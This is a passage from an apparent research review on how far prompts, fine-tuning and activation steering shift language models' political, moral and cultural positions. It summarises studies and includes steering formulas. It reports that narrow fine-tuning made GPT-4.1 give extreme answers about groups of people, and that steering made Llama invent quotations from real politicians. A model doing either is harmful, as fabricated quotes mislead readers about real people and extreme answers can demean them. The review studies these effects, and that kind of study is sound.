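Here the prompt produced a wider range than training in all three models. In Llama-3-8B, the two outermost positions were 0.76 apart with the prompt and 0.53 apart with training. One likely reason is that the task stated the party of each bill's sponsor. A model told to be conservative can move far in that direction by backing Republican bills, whereas on the Compass it has to infer a conservative's view of each statement.

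In this test, the trained version was closer to its group's average in only 8 of 15 comparisons, which does not support the claim by Paschalides and colleagues that the trained models consistently matched real politicians better. Even that count is uncertain, because the paper gives an average of 0.25 for Left-Wing members of Congress in an appendix, while its main results imply about 0.31.

### Narrow lessons, broad shifts

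Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on narrower data. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way, in dry academic prose that would pass a content filter. They then asked the trained versions about subjects absent from the data, and another model rated how far left or right each answer leaned. The shift is the average rating after training minus the average before.

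The right-wing economics data moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the left-wing data moved it to the left. Questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-3 and in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. GPT-4.1's score on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

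For comparison, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it that it had answered this way before and should do so again. They repeated this with five different draws of examples. The prompted model moved in the same direction as the trained one but not as far. The researchers call this difference *amplification*.

They also measured how extreme the answers became, using 85 questions that probe hard-right views and 85 that probe hard-left ones. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

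| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-wing economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-wing economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Training can apparently make a model more willing to say extreme things in general, so not all of this is movement along a left-right axis. The version trained on right-wing economics scored slightly higher on the hard-left questions than on the hard-right ones, and a version trained on pseudoscience about food had the highest scores in the table. The score is also ambiguous, because an extreme right-wing reply to a left-wing question could raise it.

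Some of the questions push the model toward an extreme answer, so the researchers looked separately at eight that only ask what it thinks of a group of people. The original model gave no extreme answers to these, while the right-wing economics version gave extreme answers 28% of the time and a version trained on a conservative country-music fan's taste in songs 51% of the time.

This is the best evidence that training can move a large model to positions it does not take by default. It is weaker evidence that prompts could not have done the same. Five examples are few compared with 200, and Bianchi and colleagues found that models moved further as the number of worked answers in the prompt rose to nine. The experiment also did not include a hardline persona, which would have told the model to be extreme in a way that five answers about economics do not.

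The shifts were smaller when the researchers rewrote the same economics answers in the friendly tone of a typical chatbot. The versions trained on balanced answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Either a balanced treatment of economics is more right-wing than the model's usual one, or the training moved the model for reasons unrelated to the views in the data.

### Can training on neutral text move a model?

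Kamal and colleagues tested that second possibility. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, two each for classification, conversation, question answering and summarization. In each pair, one dataset had strongly political text and the other was supposed to be neutral. They collected 2,693 Political Compass results from the original and fine-tuned models under different prompts and settings.

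Fine-tuning changed the scores whether or not the data were political. With each model, task and axis counted separately, the score shifted significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text.

These counts show how often the scores changed, not how far or in which direction. Political text might still cause larger or more consistent shifts. For Gemma on the classification task, the evidence for a shift on the social axis was borderline with neutral data (p = 0.04) and very strong with political data. The tests may also overstate significance, because each trained model took the Compass many times and those repeats are not independent evidence about a dataset's effect. The researchers trained several copies for only one dataset, and the results there did not differ significantly.

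Still, a shift after political training may come partly from the training process, which can change how a model handles a questionnaire, rather than from the politics in the training text. Some of the trained models could no longer answer every statement on the Compass, and the researchers had to discard those models' results. A study of how far political training moves a model therefore needs a version trained on neutral text, and should measure the shift from both that version and the original.

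### Training a model to take sides

Fine-tuning can also widen a model's range by removing its reluctance to answer. Wachter and colleagues made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta. Each version responded in its own words to 105 political statements, 105 times per statement. A separate model rated each response on a four-level agreement scale or marked it as taking no stance.

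| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The table shows how often each version avoided a stance. The original GPT-3.5 took a stance in fewer than 8% of its responses, so its default position is based only on those. A forced-choice questionnaire would have based its position on all of its responses. Among the Llama responses that took a stance, the original model fell between its liberal and conservative versions.

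For GPT-3.5, the largest change was therefore from avoiding political statements to answering them. That does not require training, since seven newer models almost always answered when Bućan and colleagues told them to reply with a single label. But the two studies used different models, and Wachter and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for a clear stance, so it is unclear how much of the effect a good instruction would have produced.

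### How do researchers find a political direction?

The internal numbers that activation steering changes are called activations, and each layer of the model passes its own set to the next. To find a direction, researchers give the model many pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a left-wing and a right-wing answer to the same question, and record the activations for each. In the most common method, contrastive activation addition, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

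direction = average activation for left-wing answers − average activation for right-wing answers

steered activation = original activation + λ × direction

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the push, with positive values moving the model left here and negative values moving it right. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes finding the direction by taking the main line of variation among the pairs, or by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that separates left from right using only the activations.

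Activation steering depends on political views lying roughly along a straight line inside the model. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) reports evidence for this, using linear probes to detect political perspective in the activations. But a direction that predicts a text's politics may have little influence on what the model writes.

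In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the best direction in the model's 18th layer ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, compared with about 72% for the difference between the two parties' average activations. When she asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64% of the time, so its activations contained more political information than its answers expressed.

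Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 political sentences, with uneven results. The model described a national health insurance plan as fair and effective when pushed left, and as a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. But when the sentence was about repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal in both cases, though the push toward the Republican side changed its argument and the people it cited.

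Steering also led the model to invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians and commentators. In some cases, a rightward push made the text sound more Republican by adding a Republican speaker. A judge that rates essays might score such a text as a large shift, although much of the change is in who is speaking. Even with the political direction removed, some completions leaned left and at least one leaned right, possibly because the model stores political leanings in more than one direction.

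### Steerability as a slope

The IBM steerability index compares two positions, one with steering and one without. Activation steering has a strength that researchers can vary continuously, so they can instead measure how much each increase in strength changes the answers. Tan and colleagues (2024) defined steerability in this way, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use the same definition:

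preference = score of the desired answer − score of the opposite answer

steerability = slope of the best straight line through average preference plotted against λ

The scores are the model's raw values for the two answers before it turns them into probabilities. If the average preference is −0.5 at λ = −1, 1.0 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = 1, the steerability is 1.5.

How far a model can be moved depends on both its slope and how large λ can get before the model stops being coherent. Suppose one model has a slope of 2 but writes nonsense beyond λ = 1, and another has a slope of 1 but stays coherent up to λ = 4. The second model can move twice as far. Even a large shift may leave a model's choice unchanged if its initial preference is strong. If its preference for a liberal answer falls from 6 to 4, the probability of that answer, out of the two, drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

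Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for ways to predict whether a steering direction will work before using it. Across six models and 38 datasets, steerability was higher when the activations for the two kinds of answer were far apart relative to the scatter within each kind. The correlation was 0.76, so this measure accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. In an artificial setting where they knew the true direction, the measure also tracked how accurately the method recovered it. A model can therefore seem hard to steer because the examples gave a poor direction, so a failed attempt is weak evidence about the model's politics.

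An average slope can also hide opposite effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes earlier findings that steering that works on average often has no effect on some questions and backfires on others, and that some behaviors do not respond at all. On a political questionnaire, a small shift in the total score could come from a few large changes partly cancelled by shifts in the opposite direction.

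### Where the straight line ends

At high strength, the effect of steering is no longer linear in strength, and *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that straight lines did not fit its measurements. The slope then depends on which strengths the researcher tried, and comparing slopes is not very informative once the effect reaches its maximum. The paper proposes measuring how much more strength one setting needs than another to produce the same effect, which still works when the relationship is not linear.

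The same multiplier can also produce pushes of different strengths at different layers of a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies steering with single internal features in two models. In the smaller one, typical activations were about 75 units long at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, near the end of the network. Because the researchers scaled the push to the activations, the same settings pushed about two and a half times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. In the larger model, most features near the end needed a stronger push than the experiment allowed. When steering shows no effect at one layer, the push may have been too weak, or so strong that it made the text incoherent.

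Newer models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering toward honesty and compassion in Qwen3.6-27B. When the researchers applied the same steering throughout the text, quality fell as they increased the strength. More selective methods preserved quality better.

Activation steering may leave a model unable to write coherently before it reaches the end of the axis, which persona prompts rarely do. A model playing a hardliner still writes normal sentences, even when a stronger persona no longer moves its score. Multiple-choice tests can miss this loss of fluency, because software can read a preference between two options from a model that can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that they did not check fluency.

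### Which models switch sides, and which refuse?

*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tried prompts and activation steering on the same political statements. It compared Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using 1,000 statements from the "politically liberal" part of the Anthropic dataset that the IBM researchers also used. Kabir and colleagues used 874 of the statements to find a steering direction and kept the other 126 for testing.

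The prompts told the model to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or as itself, and included a liberal argument, a conservative argument or none. The assigned role mattered more than the argument. Gemma could answer in either political role, but Llama often refused when the researchers told it to be conservative or gave it conservative arguments, mostly on disputed social topics.

In this experiment, activation steering moved Gemma more than Llama, as prompts had, and did not overcome Llama's resistance. In a first test across layers, steering lowered Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's only from 96% to 80%. When the researchers increased the strength, Gemma gave more and more conservative answers with almost no refusals, while Llama mainly refused more often. The drawback of Gemma's flexibility was that its conservative answers changed more under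 opposing arguments.

Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *ideological depth*, meaning how rich a model's internal representation of politics is and how well the model follows political instructions without refusing. Using software that breaks activations down into individual features, they found that a typical statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. They conclude that Llama refuses because it has too few political concepts to build a conservative answer.

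The feature count only weakly supports this, because it includes every feature that a statement activated, political or not. When the researchers counted only features that responded more to one side's answers than to the other's, Gemma had about twice as many as Llama. The software for Llama was also built for the version without instruction training, so it may have missed features in the version they tested.

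Other results suggest that Llama can produce conservative answers. In the 200,000-persona study, the software blocked refusals, and a right-authoritarian label moved Llama-3.1-8B further on both axes than it moved any of the other three small models. Tam steered the same model's activations to produce conservative arguments. Llama also refuses on disputed social topics, as we would expect if Meta had trained it to be careful there. The tasks differ, so a lack of ability may still play some part, but training to refuse explains more of the evidence.

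The reason a model refuses to express a view matters for measuring its range. A model that refuses because of its safety training can already express the view, and changing the answer format may be enough to bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, no prompt will help and only new training data might.

### A wider range or a new starting point?

Unlike prompting and activation steering, fine-tuning moves the model's default position. This doesn't necessarily widen the range of positions the model can adopt, and training could even narrow it. A model trained hard on one outlook might become worse at following instructions to adopt the opposite one.

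The existing comparisons leave this question open. Paschalides and colleagues combined training with prompts, but their prompts always named the position the model had already learned. They did not, for example, tell a Conservative-Right version to answer as a progressive. The five trained versions of Mistral together cover a range of positions, but someone who deploys one version gets only the positions that prompts can reach from it, and nobody has measured those.

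Activation steering is better suited than personas to reaching the positions between those that personas reach. Because the steering strength λ can take any value, a researcher can increase it gradually and see whether the answers shift bit by bit or jump. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of conservative answers rose steadily with λ, so the model seems to have a continuous range, at least between its liberal default and an even split.

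## Do moral and cultural values move as far as political positions?

Prompts can also move language models a long way on moral and cultural scales, but the published figures don't show whether the range of movement is wider or narrower than in politics. Shifts on these scales are harder to judge, because a value profile is realistic only if many scores are right at once.

### Circles, foundations and maps

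The psychologist Shalom Schwartz groups what people find important in life into ten basic values, or about 20 in finer versions, including security, achievement and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction (independence and creativity) is next to stimulation (novelty and change), and both are opposite conformity. People who rate one value highly therefore tend to rate its neighbours highly and its opposites low. A prompt that raises a model's self-direction score but leaves its conformity score unchanged does not reproduce this pattern.

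Moral foundations theory divides moral judgment into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the summary in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. Researchers have therefore used the theory to look for political leanings in models, as Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) do in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. A person can score high on all five foundations, because they are not opposite ends of a scale.

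The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. It uses ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as happiness, God and national pride. A model can land where no country does, because a country's point averages many people's answers while a model's is closer to that of a single respondent.

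### Does raising one value lower its opposite?

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) told six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, to answer as a person who holds one particular value. They call this instruction a *value anchor*. The anchor for one kind of conformity, for example, is "obeying all rules and laws". Each model then rated how similar it was to the people described in 57 questionnaire items, which cover 19 values.

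The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and values on the far side scored lowest, so the averaged scores formed a curve resembling a sine wave. The curves were similar for every model except Gemma 2 9B. If the curves use centred scores, as the paper's value rankings do, some of the drop is automatic, because centring subtracts the average answer, so raising some scores lowers others. But centring does not determine which values fall, so the low point opposite the anchor is good evidence that the models produced the human pattern instead of raising one score alone.

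Rozen and colleagues also compared the models' full set of correlations between values with those of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They drew both as maps on which correlated values sit close together, then measured the mismatch, where 0 means identical maps. The mismatch was 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors and 0.42 to 0.92 with no persona. The second range is weak evidence about the models' default values, because without a persona their answers either barely varied between sessions or contradicted each other. At the higher of two temperatures, descriptions of age, gender, job and hobby fitted slightly better than anchors for Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17).

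A good fit shows that a model's anchored personas differ from one another much as people do. It doesn't show how far an anchor moved the model from its default. Chen and Shen (2026) measured shifts from the default in *Value Alignment Tax*. They had four models judge actions in thousands of short scenarios and converted the judgments into a score from −1 to 1 for each of ten Schwartz values. They then added two, four or eight examples to the prompt to strengthen security or to weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. The table gives the range of gains across the three example counts.

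| Model | Security (strengthen) | Power (weaken) | Hedonism (weaken) | Stimulation (weaken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.18 to −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

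The paper defines a gain as the later score minus the earlier one, so successfully weakening a value would give a negative gain. Yet it treats higher gains as better for all four values. The table therefore probably counts movement in the requested direction as positive. If so, GPT-4o-mini moved opposite to the request on stimulation.

The largest gain covers 42% of the two-point scale, but security and power never moved more than 13%, perhaps because the models already leaned in the prompted direction and had little room to move further. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models tend by default to favour security and reject power.

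Chen and Shen also checked whether different values shifted together from one scenario to the next. They report structured joint movement that resembles how human values are organized, but it was weak. Their index of joint movement stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 whether the gain was 0.02 or 0.83. Assuming the index leaves out each value's correlation with itself, this corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between the shifts in two values. The contrast with value anchors may come from the task. An instruction to be a certain person suggests a whole set of values, while a few examples about security don't obviously imply anything about hedonism.

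In activation steering, how closely the directions for different values match the circle depends on the method used to find them. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 20 values with seven methods, mainly in Qwen3.5-9B. If the directions match the circle, those for neighbouring values should be similar. Four methods derive a direction from the difference between activations on contrasting answers, and their directions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.51 with the circle. The other three optimize the direction to produce the desired answers, and their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12, not significantly different from zero. Both groups raised the target value about equally well, so a model can gain on one value without its other values shifting as the circle predicts.

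These figures are for the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. In the instruction-tuned version, the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33.

Behavior showed the same split between methods. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward one value and tested the others, only the first group of methods shifted those other values in the pattern of the circle. The researchers describe this as suppressing opposing values, but they had subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average change in each tested value, so a negative result means that a value rose less than expected, not necessarily that it fell. The test questions also paired an answer expressing the value with a neutral one, so steering could have raised all 20 values to some degree.

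### Moral foundations: large contrasts and empty answers

An early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), found that prompts could make a model stress a chosen moral foundation or resemble a known political ideology. Later evidence on resemblance to political groups is less favourable. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) gave 12 models a moral foundations questionnaire, both without a persona and with three political personas. The models' answers correlated only weakly with those of real people, and the conservative personas matched actual conservatives especially badly. Those personas consisted mainly of ideological keywords, so the models had to infer the moral profile.

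Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared six small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with 1,282 Norwegians. Scores on each foundation range from 6 to 36. The Norwegians averaged about 27 on care and fairness and 20 to 22 on the other three foundations. By default, Gemma 4 E4B scored about 33 on care and fairness, so those scores could rise by only about 3 points. Its other scores were close to the Norwegians'.

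Only Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models passed an attention check under the standard answer scale. The other three gave answers that had little to do with the questions, which placed them near the human average on every moral foundation. As on the Political Compass, a model can look moderate without responding to the content of the questions.

The strongest test used two opposed personas, one devoted to protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, the other to loyalty, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas added the average gap between the personas on care and fairness to the average gap on the other three foundations, for a maximum possible total of 60 points.

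| Model | Total gap | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 33% |
| NorMistral-11B | about 11.5 | about 19% |
| NorMistral-7B | 1.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4 | 1% |

The last three models failed the attention check, so the tiny gaps for two of them are not evidence of firm moral views.

A third persona described a typical Norwegian survey respondent with a moderate moral outlook, without mentioning any foundation. According to the paper, it brought the three attentive models 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average in squared distance, which is 25% to 52% closer in ordinary distance. The measure accounts for how much people vary, and by construction the respondents' squared distances average about 5. Gemma 4 started at 3.65, so it was already closer to the Norwegian average than respondents typically are.

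Some of this movement could come from the answer format. Reversing the numbering of the answer scale cut Gemma 4's squared distance from 5.42 to 2.80 without a persona, a larger change than the persona produced. In Qwen3-8B, the persona raised the pass rate on the attention check with the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%, so it changed how well the model read the questions as well as its answers.

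Activation steering was much less selective. Steering Gemma 4 toward loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority and purity by at least as much and lowered care and fairness by almost 8. Loyalty, authority and purity go together in people too, so their joint rise is plausible, but the fall in care is not, because Norwegians who score high on loyalty tend to score somewhat higher on care as well. The steering seems mostly to have evened out the five scores, which all ended between 27 and 31. Steering in the opposite direction raised loyalty slightly instead of lowering it.

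However, Andersen and Dichas tested a weak version of the method. They built each direction from a single pair of sentences, applied it at one layer, and chose its strength using NorMistral-7B, which had failed the attention check.

### Moving a model to another country

The cultural map gives each request a measurable target, which most political personas lack. If a prompt tells a model that it is a citizen of Jordan, researchers can measure how far its answers are from those of real Jordanians.

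*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this test. By default, five GPT models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five newer open-weight models. It also used software to rewrite the instruction to bring the answers closer to the targets, then tested the rewritten instruction on countries the software had not used. The table gives the average distance to target in map units, using the paper's most successful software setup.

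| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of…" | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The simple country prompt closed 29% to 56% of the average distance. Llama 4 seemed the least steerable with that prompt but came closest to its targets with the optimized one, so a ranking of models by range can depend on the prompt. Llama 3.3 did best with the simple prompt, so optimization doesn't always help.

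How much closer a model gets depends heavily on the country. The optimized instruction brought GPT-OSS-120B only 0.14 units closer to the United States, which was already nearby, but 4.29 units closer to Jordan. The model must have moved at least that far to get closer to Jordan, mostly toward the survival end of the map and away from its default emphasis on self-expression.

Small changes in tone can also move models a long way. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested 12 models with neutral, friendly and combative instructions that named no country. Tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.1. For comparison, the simple country prompt brought the five models in the table 0.8 to 1.4 units closer to their targets. A country effect measured with one wording could therefore be mostly noise in a model as sensitive as Mistral-7B.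 Eren and colleagues averaged over several wordings, which should reduce this problem.

Two of the 12 models could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama-3.1-8B would not rate whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable under any of the prompts. Kabir and colleagues saw similar refusals from the same model on disputed social topics. AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, declined the question on national pride. Leaving such models out makes the rest look easier to place, and perhaps easier to move, than models in general.

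### From moral instructions to the Political Compass

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a moral instruction would change a model's political positions. The researchers gave 12 models a moral profile, a set of answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected one moral value, then had them answer the 62 Compass statements. Besides the five foundations, the values included utilitarianism (judging actions by their overall benefit) and deontology (judging them by duties and rules).

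The table gives the average shift from rejecting a value to endorsing it, in points on the 20-point axes. Positive numbers are shifts to the right on economics and toward authoritarianism on social questions. The last column is 1 if all the models moved in the same direction on the map and close to 0 if their directions were scattered.

| Moral value | Economic shift | Social shift | Average distance moved | Agreement in direction |
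|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | 8.6 | 0.61 |
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | 7.9 | 0.57 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | 7.6 | 0.87 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | 6.2 | 0.63 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | 5.5 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.4 | +2.0 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| Deontology | −1.5 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 0.36 |

The directions of the shifts match the usual link between moral foundations and politics in people. Fairness and care mainly moved the models on the economic axis, while authority, loyalty and purity mainly moved them on the social axis. Authority had the most consistent effect, shifting 11 of the 12 models toward the authoritarian end and none the other way.

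Fairness and care moved models the furthest, but the directions in which the models moved agreed only moderately. This measure of agreement counts every model equally, even one that hardly moved. Dividing the length of the average shift by the average distance moved gives larger movements more weight, and raises the agreement to 0.86 for care and 0.88 for fairness. The disagreement therefore came mainly from models that hardly moved.

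The distances are measured between two steered positions, not from a model's default position. They may be large partly because an instruction to reject care or fairness is strange and extreme. They are unlikely to result from models simply copying the "agree" or "disagree" answers in the moral questionnaire. When Yuan and colleagues replaced those answers with a sentence stating that the model strongly endorsed or rejected a value, all five foundations moved the models further. For utilitarianism, however, agreement in direction fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Part of its original effect may have come from the historical dilemmas in that questionnaire rather than from utilitarianism itself.

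When the model had to act as a political strategist and choose answers that would attract a voter with the given moral profile, the average distance rose to 11.7 points for fairness and 10.2 for authority. A model may exaggerate in this role because it is choosing answers to appeal to the voter's strongest concern. In a separate test of four Qwen2.5 models, the one with 32 billion parameters changed sides most often and the one with 7 billion least. The 72-billion model fell in between, so responsiveness did not rise steadily with size.

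A small human comparison supports the direction of the results for utilitarianism and deontology. People who tended to give utilitarian answers were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who did not, while people who tended to give deontological answers were further left and more libertarian. The models' economic shift for utilitarianism was three times the human gap. This doesn't show that models exaggerate the connection, because the researchers sorted people by their existing, often mixed views but told the models to take a side.

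### Can moral and political ranges be compared?

Converting the results to shares of their scales allows only a rough comparison. The hardline political personas in the May 2026 audit were 81% of the economic axis apart, while the opposed moral personas were 33% to 54% of the maximum apart in the three attentive models. But the political personas were longer and more extreme, and they were tested on large commercial services instead of small open models. The gains on Schwartz values run from a default to one steered position, so they measure only half of a range. The studies of the cultural map can't be converted this way because they measure distances in map units and report no fixed poles.

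The Compass results of Yuan and colleagues can be compared with the political studies because they use the same questionnaire. In the test by Bernardelle and colleagues, opposed ideological labels put the average positions of the three large models about 11 points apart, and those of the four small models about 4 points apart. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the moral foundations produced gaps of 5.5 to 8.6 points in a group of mostly small models. A moral instruction can apparently change a model's political answers about as much as a short political label. Both sets of results measure political positions, so they do not show how far a model's moral scores would move.

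The benchmark by Miehling and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because it steers ethical and political traits in the same models with the same kind of prompt. However, the models already score high on both liberalism and virtue ethics before steering, which leaves little room to raise those scores. The existing figures therefore show that moral and cultural answers can be moved, but not whether they move more or less than political ones.
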